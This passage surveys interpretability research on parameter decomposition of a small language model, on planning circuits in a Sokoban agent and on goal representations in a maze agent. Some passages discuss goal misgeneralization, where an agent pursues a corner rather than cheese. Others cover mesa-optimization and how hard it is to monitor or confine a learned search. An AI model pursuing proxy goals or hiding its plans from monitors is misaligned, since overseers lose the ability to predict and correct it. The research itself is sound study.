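A rank-one subcomponent isn't necessarily simple. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that some seemed to serve two unrelated functions, depending on whether the input pointed along or against their input direction. They added a penalty that grows slightly faster than frequency of use, so the penalty for one subcomponent needed for half of all tokens is larger than the combined penalty for two that are each needed for a quarter.

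### Earlier versions on toy networks

The first version, Braun and colleagues' attribution-based parameter decomposition, gave every component a full set of network weights. It used gradients to estimate which components mattered for an input and kept a fixed number of them. One test network computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, so each function used several neurons and each neuron served several functions. The method found a component for each function, and it also did so, with more errors, when the neurons were divided between two layers. But each component took up as much memory as the whole network, and the results depended on guessing how many components an input needs.

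*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the full-sized components with rank-one subcomponents, introduced the learned values of g, and chose r at random. Both methods recovered the five directions in the toy model that stores five features in two dimensions. The earlier method's components were about 11 percent too small, while the new one's were within 1 percent of the right size.

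The two methods gave different results for the output matrix of the 100-function network. The earlier method split it into about 100 pieces, roughly one per function, while the later one found a single block that the network used for every input. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think the earlier result was wrong because of a badly chosen setting. Even in a toy network, then, a neat division into functions can come from the method's settings.

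### Why an adversary chooses the removals

The third requirement is much stricter than requiring the model to work with all the unneeded subcomponents removed. Suppose we add [5, 5; 0, 0] and its negative alongside the two parts of W. The four matrices still sum to W, and removing both new ones changes nothing. Removing only the negative one changes the output for (1, 1) from (6, 2) to (16, 2). A test that always removed the pair together would not detect that their effects cancel.

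A decomposition could also be trivial, with one component for every training example, each giving the right output on its own, plus a leftover component that makes the sum correct. Keeping only the component for a given example would always produce the right answer, but the components would amount to a lookup table. Such components fail when the others are partly switched on.

There are too many combinations to test, and random samples rarely include the worst ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition on random removals alone, they could still find removals that made the model's predictions worse than chance. The 2026 method therefore adds an adversary, which adjusts r by gradient ascent to maximize the damage while the decomposition is trained to minimize it. The adversary can weaken a subcomponent only to the extent that the helper network has marked it as unneeded.

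An unlimited adversary would make even good decompositions fail. In superposition, each inactive computation adds a little noise, and the positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. An adversary could remove only the negative contributions, leaving a large error. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same removals across a whole batch of texts, so it has to exploit systematic flaws.

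### How well the parts reproduce the model

The language model has 67 million parameters and four layers, with six attention heads in each. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold 28 million of those parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, with an average of 205 needed per token.

The table shows the model's prediction error on new text. The last column shows how far through training the original model was, as a share of total computation, when it had the same error.

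| Version of the model | Error | Equivalent point in training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded subcomponents weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The needed subcomponents reproduce much of the model's behaviour, but they lose most of what it learned late in training.

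The gap is larger under the adversary. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far it could move the model's predictions from the original ones, using the KL divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimization, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Assigning the same probability to all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would give at most 10.8. So with enough searching, the adversary can find a combination of supposedly unneeded subcomponents that wrecks the model's predictions.

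The number of parts seems to depend more on the network than on the settings. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (they counted slightly differently here). In the same test on transcoders, which imitate MLP layers using wider layers with few active features, the number of features used rose almost in proportion to the number available.

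The subcomponents themselves are less stable. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starting points and matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.28, where 1 means the same direction in weight space and untrained subcomponents score about 0.01. They suggest that a network may have a space of equally faithful decompositions. If so, it is hard to call any particular subcomponent *the* mechanism for something.

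The interpretability test required a language model to identify which of five text excerpts did not activate a given subcomponent. The model did about as well with subcomponents as with ordinary transcoder features, as long as values of g below 0.1 were ignored.

### Attention across several heads

Researchers have usually studied attention one head at a time. A head compares a query from the current token with keys from earlier tokens to determine how much attention each one gets. In the second layer of this model, one head puts about 60 percent of its attention on the previous token, and researchers would conventionally label it the "previous token head".

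The decomposition instead traced this behaviour to two subcomponents, one in the query matrix, which the model needs on 97 percent of tokens, and one in the key matrix, which it needs on nearly 100 percent. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect. Treating each head as a module would have split one mechanism across several modules.

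Another query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It usually matters only when a word such as "it" or "there" comes before the verb, because matching key subcomponents respond to those words. These query and key subcomponents work together mainly in one attention head and partly in a second. They form a crude detector that sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

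### A pronoun and a bracket

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the subcomponents behind this prediction, and which ones they found depended heavily on whether the search included an adversary.

Without an adversary, six subcomponents were enough to predict "her". They form two pathways. One carries information about femaleness from "princess" to the next word through attention, and the other detects the verb "lost" and raises the probability of an object pronoun. On their own, the six gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model did. But when an adversary controlled the subcomponents left out, the probability fell below 0.0005.

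With an adversary, the search kept 150 subcomponents, and the probability under attack was 0.443. For "The prince lost his crown", it kept 160, 95 of which were also in the first set at the same positions. Running the 150 alone raised the probability of "her" to 1.000, so this set also seems to leave out whatever makes the full model less certain. This is partly because the search rewarded a high probability for "her" rather than one close to the full model's 0.586.

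Bushnaq and colleagues argue that most methods for finding subnetworks share this weakness, because few use an adversary. The criticism applies to the learned masks described earlier when researchers treat a working subnetwork as the whole mechanism. It matters less for the double-addition result, which holds whether or not the mask was complete.

The second case was a prompt that opens an angle bracket and then lists u and v. The model predicts the closing bracket with a probability of 0.547, and the search kept 158 subcomponents. Attention in the second layer carries information about the bracket forward, which helps trigger a more specific lookup in the third layer. Removing two MLP subcomponents reduced the probability to 0.046 and made other closing symbols more likely. The model could still predict that something needed closing, but it had largely lost the ability to select the right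 symbol.

### An edit by hand

If a subcomponent does one job, changing it should affect that job and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in one matrix that respond to the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in a smiley. They redirected the output of one of these towards the letter "o", which made the model turn emoticons into surprised faces.

For comparison, the researchers trained LoRA adapters, which are small low-rank additions to the same matrix, to make the same change. An adapter trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit, both near emoticons and elsewhere. An adapter trained on ten did better near emoticons but worse on other text. *Paper Summary*, published by Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, says the edit shows that the method "identifies real computational machinery". The edit supports this for one subcomponent,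 but the paper itself calls the example cherry-picked.

A later hackathon project, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, fine-tuned the same model through chosen subcomponents. Performance improved when the fine-tuning switched to the single subcomponent whose label mentioned only German. This result is encouraging but comes from one exploratory case.

### Small parts or large modules?

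A rank-one matrix is a very small unit, and a module in the sense used so far would normally contain many. Description length offers a way to decide which subcomponents belong together. Bushnaq and colleagues sort them into k groups and minimize

Σ_i s_i (log₂ k + α r_i),

where s_i is the number of tokens that need group i and r_i is the number of subcomponents in it. Each time the model needs a group, the description has to name it, which takes log₂ k bits, and to spell out its contents, which costs α for each subcomponent. Merging two subcomponents saves a name whenever the model needs both, but wastes space whenever it needs only one.

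Two equally common subcomponents are worth merging if

α < (c/(1 − c)) × (log₂ k)/2,

where c is the probability that the model needs one given that it needs the other. With 10,000 groups and α set to 10, for instance, c would have to be above about 0.6. Unlike the n-cut, this criterion ignores connection strength. Two subcomponents in distant layers form a group if the model tends to need them together.

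The bracket circuit contained two such groups. One responds to opening angle brackets and has subcomponents in two layers. The other has four subcomponents and responds to several kinds of opening symbol. The paper rarely uses its groups elsewhere, because the subcomponents were usually interpretable without them. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully. Their algorithm also groups only subcomponents needed at the same token, so it can miss a mechanism whose query acts at one token and whose key acts at another.

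They also roughly measured how strongly subcomponents interact in the first MLP layer. Many of the strong interactions fell within groups, and a few subcomponents interacted with almost all the others. But the measure rises when two subcomponents are active together, and the algorithm also chose the groups by what was active together, so the method itself produces some of this pattern.

The evidence therefore favours many small mechanisms over a few large modules. Most subcomponents are inactive on any given token, and the method can find them without anyone specifying their functions in advance. But training explicitly rewards this inactivity, and the paper compares its results with transcoders and repeated runs, not with a shuffled copy of the network. A single subcomponent also rarely performs a whole function, since handling even one pronoun seems to involve about 150 subcomponents across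 all four layers. Larger modules may exist, but nobody has yet looked for them carefully with this method.

Bushnaq and colleagues add that their circuit diagrams show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a particular prompt, but not what function connects them. The diagrams can't be run as a replacement for the model.

Scaling the method to larger models will take a lot of computation. Judging by its dimensions, the helper network has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model. The helper network trained on a quarter as many tokens, so decomposing the language model probably took more computation than training it. A forum post with the same title as the paper, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, nevertheless calls the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". The paper is more cautious and predicts that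 larger models will reveal new problems.

A commenter on LessWrong questioned the method's reliance on parts that matter for only a few tokens, because circuits for deception or for reasoning about consequences might be active much of the time in a model that depended on them. One of the researchers replied that the method can find constantly active mechanisms, as the previous-token pair shows, but would have trouble separating several circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token. An agent that plans at every step might contain such circuits.

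## Planning inside a Sokoban agent

The best-understood example of learned search is in a network trained to play the puzzle game Sokoban. Researchers have read the network's plans from its activations, altered those plans, and traced much of the planning process to particular weights.

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck for good. The levels in these studies have an 8-by-8 playing area with four boxes and four targets. Sokoban in general is PSPACE-complete, so no known algorithm solves every level quickly.

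### Three layers, three ticks

The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC(3,3). A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose memory has the shape of the board. Each layer's memory has 32 channels, each a grid with one number per square. A layer updates each square using the values at that square and its eight neighbours in the layer's own memory, the memory of the layer below, and an encoded picture of the board.

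The network has three of these layers and runs through all of them three times before each move, making nine updates in sequence. Each run is called a tick. The memory carries over to the next move. Dense layers at the end convert the last layer's memory into a move and an estimate of future reward.

Training rewards the network for pushing boxes onto targets and for solving the level, and slightly penalizes each step. The training is "model-free", meaning that the network has no built-in model of how moves change the board and is not trained to predict the next position.

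DRC(3,3) is much more structured than a dense network. Its designers laid out its memory to match the board, and a convolution uses the same weights at every square. A dense network would have to learn separately for each square that a box pushed right ends up one square to the right. The double-addition networks learned one function twice, but a convolution cannot learn separate copies of a function for different squares. Given this design, it is unsurprising that information about a square stays at that square. Training, however, determined what each channel does.

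### Reading plans with probes

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. An agent is planning, under this definition, if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the plans influence its actions. The definition does not require an explicit model of the world.

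They guessed that the network would plan with two concepts, each of which assigns one of five labels to every square.

- Agent approach direction: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never".
- Box push direction: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

The correct labels depend on what the agent does later, so the current board isn't enough to determine them. Bush and colleagues ran the agent through thousands of levels, labelled the squares afterwards, and trained linear probes to predict the labels from the network's memory. Each probe had only 160 parameters and used only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for one square.

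"Never" is the correct label for most squares, so a probe could be highly accurate by always predicting it. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score. For each label, F1 combines the share of the probe's predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. The macro score averages F1 over the five labels. The table gives these scores and the results of a steering experiment, described below.

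| Input | Probe score: agent direction | Probe score: box direction | Steering the agent's route (random vectors) | Steering a box's route (random vectors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 94.6% (33.7%) | 56.2% (31.5%) |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 90.1% (29.8%) | 72.7% (30.9%) |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 98.8% (27.8%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |
| The board itself | 0.23 | 0.25 | – | – |

Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the probes' input raised their scores by at most 0.08, but it doubled the scores of probes given only the board. Each square's part of the plan is therefore stored mostly at that square.

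Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network instead stores a list of moves, such as "left, left, up". Probes that read a layer's entire memory to predict the agent's move one to ten steps ahead did only somewhat better than probes that read the board, so the network seems to store its plan as a map of directions across the board rather than as a list.

### Watching a plan form

The arrows usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, some routes grow forward from boxes, others grow backward from targets, and several grow at once. Bush and colleagues compare this to a parallel bidirectional search.

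The evidence for evaluation comes mainly from examples. In one level, the decoded plan first sent a box down a corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box and target. Within a few ticks, the plan switched to a longer route that kept the corridor open. In five examples, Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route partway through the level, and the plan changed each time. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in only three of five examples. They suggest the network may treat some routes as finished and stop searching.

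A more systematic test used levels where the obvious first push blocks a corridor that has another box and target at its far end. To detect the problem, a search has to work back along the corridor. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for up to five "thinking steps", each adding three ticks. The agent solved at least half the levels without extra time when the corridor had length 2, but needed three thinking steps to do so when it had length 14. A search that advances square by square would need more time for longer corridors, whereas a fixed habit of reacting to the board would not obviously need it.

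### Steering the agent

A probe has a vector w_k for each label k. To make the network represent a square as having that label, Bush and colleagues added the vector to the memory g at that square:

g′ = g + w_k.

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short route. They added the "never" vector along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one, and counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

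As the table shows, steering worked much better than adding random vectors of similar size, although the random results varied widely. In the paper's examples, the plans decoded after the intervention also followed the long route. The agent could not solve any of another 200 levels without thinking steps, but suitable edits let it solve many of them immediately. These experiments show that the network uses the information the probes detect.

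Bush and colleagues also probed the network after every million training steps for the first 50 million. The network began to benefit from thinking steps in the same period in which the two concepts became readable. This is consistent with the network using the concepts to plan, but many abilities improve early in training, so the steering results are stronger evidence.

### Path channels

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plans of a separately trained DRC(3,3) without probes. They inspected all 96 channels by eye and found that many are maps of future moves, which they call path channels. In a "box right" channel, for example, strong activation at a square means that the agent will push a box there to the right.

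The table lists every group. The last column shows how often editing a group changed the agent's move in a test on 10,000 moves.

| Group | Channels | What the channels represent | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box path | 20 | Future pushes in one direction | 86.3% |
| Agent path | 10 | Future steps in one direction | 53.2% |
| Combined path | 29 | Future moves in several directions | – |
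| Next move, at the agent's square | 4 | The agent's next step | 98.9% |
| Next move, across the whole grid | 4 | The same, copied to every square | 99.7% |
| Entities | 8 | Mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | – |
| Unlabelled | 21 | No clear pattern | – |

Editing the box-path and agent-path channels together scored 88.1 percent. The agent-path channels scored lower on their own because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. On the same test, probes scored 82.5 percent for box movements and 20.7 percent for agent movements. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that probes also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. The nearly perfect scores for the next-move channels are weak evidence of planning, since these channels come just before the output.

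Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, while others cover steps 10 to 50. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the earlier one is over, then moves to a short-term channel.

The labels are less certain for some groups. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activation from the board and the agent's future moves. The predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.66 for box-path channels, 0.48 for combined-path channels and 0.40 for unlabelled channels. The last two figures are close, so combined-path channels are not sharply distinct from channels with no clear pattern.

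### One plan, step by step

The weights that connect the path channels show how a plan grows. Suppose a box is in the top-left corner of a 3-by-3 area, its target is in the bottom-right corner, a wall fills the centre, and open floor surrounds the area. The box can go down and then right, or right and then down. The following account simplifies the real network, in which several channels share each role.

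1. Kernels that read the board activate "down" and "right" at the box's square. They also activate "down" just above the target and "right" just to its left, because one push from either square would finish the job.
2. Extension kernels lengthen each fragment by one square per update. From the box, "down" spreads to the square below and "right" to the next square across. From the target, "down" spreads back to the top-right corner and "right" to the bottom-left corner.
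3. Turn kernels link a fragment in one direction to a fragment in another. They are weaker than the kernels that continue straight ahead, so the network prefers to turn only when it can't go on. Both routes are now complete:

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Box: ↓ and → | → | ↓ |
| ↓ | Wall | ↓ |
| → | → | Target |

4. The extension kernels would carry the arrows on past the target. Negative signals from the encoded board and the target channels cancel this overshoot.
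5. "Down" and "right" are both active at the box's square. Short-term channels for different directions suppress one another at the same square, so a small lead grows until one direction remains. Taufeeque and colleagues call this winner-takes-all. In their own level with two equally good routes, "down" won because its channel reinforces itself more strongly.
6. To push the box down, the agent has to stand above it. An agent-path channel therefore copies the "down" arrow one square up, and other agent-path kernels connect that square to the agent. The next-move channels pick out the first step.

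If there is also a wall in the bottom-left corner, the downward route runs into it, and the wall produces a negative value in the "down" channel. The kernel that normally extends routes backward from targets carries this negative value back to the box, where it weakens "down" and leaves "right" stronger. The network therefore backtracks with the same weights that it uses to extend a plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested these mechanisms by changing them. When they deleted the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. When they made the negative values at a wall positive, the plan continued through the wall. They repeated the second test on transitions from 512 levels, choosing squares where the plan had suddenly weakened beside a negative value. Making the value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1 percent of cases in long-term channels and 48.9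 percent in short-term ones, where negative values also come from the winner-takes-all mechanism.

### Ablation, larger boards and other networks

In an ablation test, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a group of channels had carried over from earlier steps and let the channels recompute their values from a single observation. Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6 percent, while doing it to the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5 percent. Because there are more path channels, the researchers also tested random sets of 37 of them, which cut the solve rate by 41.3 percent. Path channels therefore hold most of the memory that planning needs, but the other channels contribute too.

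The researchers tested the extension kernels on a larger board. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, including the outer walls, and on a 40-by-40 level its plans faded after 10 to 15 squares. If extension kernels build plans, strengthening them should make plans reach further. Multiplying the recurrent weights by 1.2 did this, and the agent solved the level. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix reports that at 1.4 the plan became stuck in a loop. The fix is fragile whichever factor is correct. The original output layers work only at the original board size, so the researchers used a small probe to choose the moves.

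The researchers looked for the same structures in four more networks trained from different random starting points. An automatic method found 28 to 36 path and next-move channels in each, compared with 38 in the original network. All four had extension kernels, and most showed a clear winner-takes-all pattern. This is better evidence of stability than most decompositions of language models have, though all five networks have the same architecture and play the same game.

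The account still doesn't explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square can change which plan it picks. Many individual kernels also depart from the idealized pattern, which is clearest in averages.

### Exposed but not confined

Each of the three layers has 32 channels, of which 19, 20 and 20 respectively are path channels. To confine the search by sealing off these channels, developers would have to isolate over 60 percent of the network's memory.

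Many connections would cross even that boundary. The kernels that detect boxes, targets and walls write directly into the path channels, and signals about walls and targets keep correcting the plan as it grows. Functions also overlap within channels, since one of the channels that pass on the agent's next move also represents future box movements.

The ablation results don't show that the search is separable either. The network has only one task, so the experiment could not show whether removing the search would leave some other ability intact.

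Only four channels carry the next move from the plan to the output. Developers could monitor or block these channels, but monitoring them would reveal only the next move, which developers could learn just as easily by watching the agent. The plan itself, which would show what the agent intends to do many steps ahead, is in the much larger set of path channels.

The spread across every layer may be partly because the architecture has few layers and runs them repeatedly. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC with nine layers and one tick per move. Its box plans were reliably readable only in layers 6 to 8, and its agent plans only in layers 8 and 9. In a convolutional network with 24 blocks and no recurrence, the box probes were most accurate around layer 10 and the agent probes around layer 16. Deeper networks may therefore concentrate more of a plan in certain layers. But these tests were preliminary,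 and linear probes could have missed earlier stages of the search.

### Where is the goal?

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer with an internal planning process and a learned value function. They compare path activations to a Q function, which estimates how good an action is in a given situation. Positive activation from targets and negative activation from obstacles spread along possible routes, and the network chooses the route with the strongest activation.

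Hubinger and colleagues require that the system explicitly represent its objective, and whether the label fits depends on how strictly one reads that requirement. The Sokoban network represents where the targets are, and its path activations work somewhat like scores. But nobody has found a separate part that represents "boxes on targets are good". That preference seems to lie in the weights that start routes at targets and boxes and favor connected routes.

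The network usually chooses the shortest route, but it does not score routes by length, even though training penalises every step. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by starting the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each route needed two more squares to reach the target, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, it chose the shorter one. The network favours the route that connects first, which is usually the shortest because plans grow at a limited speed.

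An investigator who read only the path channels would learn what the agent was about to do but would have to infer why. Bush and colleagues inferred the goal from the plans, which kept linking boxes to targets. The network formed such plans even on boards with no agent, although some of these plans later vanished.

A more direct test would edit the channels that mark targets and check whether the plans change, much as researchers have done with goal channels in a maze-solving agent. The intervention scores cover only path and next-move channels. The paper informally notes that ablating one channel that partly represents targets changed the outcome in 18 of 20 levels, but that channel also carries information about boxes and the agent's future position.

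### How much did the researchers need to know?

Both studies relied heavily on knowledge of the game. Bush and colleagues chose their two concepts in advance because a Sokoban move affects only nearby squares. They also assumed the network would store each concept linearly, at the matching position. They note that the assumption about position is unlikely to hold for every agent, especially one built from dense layers.

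Taufeeque and colleagues could recognize the path channels without probes because the channels look like routes on a Sokoban board. Their automatic method also searches for channels that predict box and agent movements. In a dense network, the same plan could be spread over neurons in no visible order, so inspecting them one at a time might reveal nothing.

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested how much of what Bush and colleagues had found AI agents could rediscover. They gave teams of agents the game, a trained network and the question of whether such a network forms internal plans. The agents worked without web access in Station, a simulated research community. On average, they rediscovered 8.33 of the 11 findings that Du and Chung had listed from the earlier paper. The agents did best at finding concepts with probes and worse at explaining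 how plans form or steering the network. They didn't discover that the network plans in both directions. The test did not cover path channels.

This is encouraging for automated inspection, but the question already suggested what to look for, and the models are newer than the original paper, so they may have seen it in training. Chung is also an author of both papers. Other AI research systems given the same materials recovered only 6 to 19 percent of the findings. According to Du and Chung, those systems chose unsuitable concepts to probe early on, which hampered all their later work.

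## The goal representation of a maze agent

Researchers have read and edited the Sokoban agent's plans but have not found a separate part of the network that holds its goal. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for a representation of the goal inside a maze-solving agent without first working out how it chooses a route. They then tried to redirect the agent by editing what they had found.

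### Cheese or corner?

The agent is a mouse in a maze that earns a reward when it reaches a piece of cheese. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained it for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* to show that an agent can stay competent in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal. They trained the first of 15 versions with the cheese always in the top-right square of the maze, the second with it somewhere in the top-right 2-by-2 area, and so on up to 15 by 15.

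Throughout training, the first version of the agent earned the same reward whether it pursued the cheese or the top-right corner. When Langosco and colleagues then put the cheese in random places, this agent ignored it and went to the corner. Agents trained with the cheese placed across larger areas found it more often, but they still relied on location unless the area was quite large.

Mini and colleagues studied the fifth version, where the ambiguity is subtler. The agent cannot earn the reward just by going to the corner, because it still has to find the cheese within a 5-by-5 area. But its training did not determine what it should do when the cheese is at the other end of the maze.

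The mazes have no loops, so there is only one shortest path between any two squares. In many mazes, the paths to the cheese and to the corner split at a square that Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They collected 5,239 mazes that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the training area. The agent reached the cheese in about 71 percent of them. In the rest, it usually headed for the corner but sometimes settled elsewhere.

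Three distances predicted with 82.4 percent accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. The most useful was the distance from the cheese to the corner, and accuracy fell to 75.9 percent without it. Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues. A single preference for cheese near the corner might predict much the same choices, so these statistics alone don't establish that the agent has more than one goal.

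They also argue that cheese attracts the agent more when it is close in a straight line, even if the walking distance is the same. This would be odd in an agent that only maximized reward, but the evidence is weak. Leaving out the straight-line distance reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and in 4 of the 13 versions they compared, its estimated effect was zero or reversed.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

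The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. Its input is a small colour image of the whole maze, and it has no memory, so it chooses each step from the current image alone. A layer about halfway through has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that roughly preserves the layout of the maze.

Mini and colleagues moved the cheese and watched these channels. In 11 of the 128, the strongest activations moved with the cheese. The researchers could find these 11 by eye only because the network is convolutional, as was the case with the Sokoban path channels.

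To test whether the agent uses these channels, they replaced the activations in all 11 with activations from a different maze. If the channels affect the agent's behaviour only by marking the cheese, the swap should not change its behaviour when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the agent's most likely action at the decision square changed 40 percent of the time when the cheese was in a different place, and 11 percent of the time when it was in the same place.

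The 40 percent figure is hard to judge without knowing how often moving the real cheese would change the same decision. The 11 percent figure shows that the channels carry something besides the cheese's location. In a second test, covering every open square in 30 mazes, swapping the 11 channels changed the action probabilities by an average of 1.26 percent when the other maze's cheese could be anywhere, and by 0.88 percent when it was in the same place. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54 and 0.60 percent. The cheese's location matters only for the selected channels, but much of their average effect remains when the location stays the same. The average may understate their importance because it gives a decisive junction the same weight as any square in a corridor.

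### Moving the marker

Mini and colleagues then edited the channels by hand. In one of them, channel 55, they set the activation at the position of a chosen square to +5.5, well above the value of around 0.6 that real cheese usually produces. Changing this one number out of 32,768 often made the agent ignore the real cheese and walk to the chosen part of the maze. At other times it ignored the edit, much as it sometimes ignores cheese.

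To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and scored how strongly the agent favoured the path to each square. If the path has t steps and the agent takes the correct action a_i at square s_i with probability π(a_i | s_i), the score is

(π(a_0 | s_0) × … × π(a_{t−1} | s_{t−1}))^(1/t).

The score is the geometric mean of the step probabilities, so long and short paths can be compared fairly. It does not measure how often the agent arrives. Suppose a path has nine steps with a probability of 0.9 each and one junction where the agent turns the right way with a probability of 0.2. The score is 0.77, but the agent walks the path without a wrong step only 8 percent of the time.

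In 13-by-13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. These scores don't mean that the agent reached two thirds of the chosen squares.

The edits worked best near the route the agent already preferred, from its starting point in the bottom left to the top-right corner. When Mini and colleagues edited the seven most effective channels, the score was about 0.9 for squares on this route but below 0.3 for squares 25 steps away from it. Part of this decline is unrelated to the edits, because the unedited agent also rarely goes to distant squares. The edits raised the score at every distance, but the agent still tended to go to the top-right corner.

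Placing real cheese on the chosen square worked better than any edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms outside the 11 channels. That is likely, but the edits are also crude, and one oversized activation may not have the same effect as the pattern real cheese produces. Bush and colleagues redirected the Sokoban agent in most levels, but their edits marked part of the route, not just a destination.

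### Adding and subtracting activations

A second method can be used without knowledge of individual channels. Mini and colleagues ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, with the mouse at the start both times. The difference between the two sets of activations is the "cheese vector". They subtracted this vector from the network's activations at every step as the agent moved through the maze.

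At the starting square, the result is trivial because subtracting the difference gives exactly the activations for a maze without cheese. At other squares, the activations are different, so the subtraction is not guaranteed to work, but it did in most of 100 mazes. At the decision square, the median probability of a step towards the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03.

They made a "top-right vector" similarly, by comparing a maze with a copy that had a path opened to the extreme top-right corner. The two vectors had opposite strengths.

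| Vector | Added | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | No clear effect | Agent mostly ignores the cheese |
| Top-right | Agent is more attracted to the corner | No clear effect |

Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector produced both effects. This is some evidence that the two influences are separable, since changing one did not disrupt the other. But neither vector works in both directions, as a vector that fully controlled the strength of a goal should.

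The cheese vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its position in the first maze, and subtracting the vector often has the same effect as hiding the cheese. Subtraction therefore seems to stop the agent from seeing cheese at one place, rather than remove a general desire for cheese. In that case, adding the vector would do little, because the agent can already see the cheese.

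The top-right vector transfers more widely. In a separate post, Turner, who supervised the project, reports that a vector from one large maze attracted the agent to the corner of another. But a vector from a very small maze sent the agent to the middle of a larger one. Small mazes sit in the middle of the image with walls around them, so their top-right corner is near the centre. The vector may attract the agent to a particular place in the image rather than to top-right corners in general.

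Turner also tried the cheese vector on the other versions of the agent. It worked in every version that goes out of its way for cheese, although less cleanly in some, so the effect is not limited to one network.

### Represented object or objective?

An agent represents an object if something inside it keeps track of the object. The object is a goal only if the agent chooses actions because they lead to it. A mouse that avoided cheese would also need to keep track of the cheese, and its channel 55 might look exactly the same.

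The edits to channel 55 move a marker on the agent's map. They don't change the weights that make the agent walk towards the marker, and they depend on those weights to work. The edits show that the agent uses the marker, which a probe could not show. But Mini and colleagues did not find a part of the network that makes cheese a goal, or one that determines whether the agent goes to the cheese or the corner.

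Locating the objective would require a different kind of edit, such as one that leaves the agent able to detect the cheese but makes it seek another object. Proposals to make a learned search safe by replacing its target would also need this kind of edit, which is much harder than changing the location of something the agent already seeks. These experiments also do not show that the maze agent searches at all, since a network could follow a marker by learned habit.

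The goal is only partly separable even if we count the marker as part of it. Eleven channels carry overlapping information, other mechanisms probably carry more, and blocking them all would still leave the attraction to the corner. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examines the last convolutional layer of the same network, where many channels indicate "up", "right", "down" or "left". When the cheese is far from the corner, these channels often indicate the direction of the corner instead of the cheese. The post suggests that the misplaced goal may be localizable to these channels, but they may only reflect a decision made in earlier layers, like the Sokoban agent's next-move channels.

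Even "cheese" may be the wrong description of what the agent seeks. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, so colour influenced its choice more than shape did.

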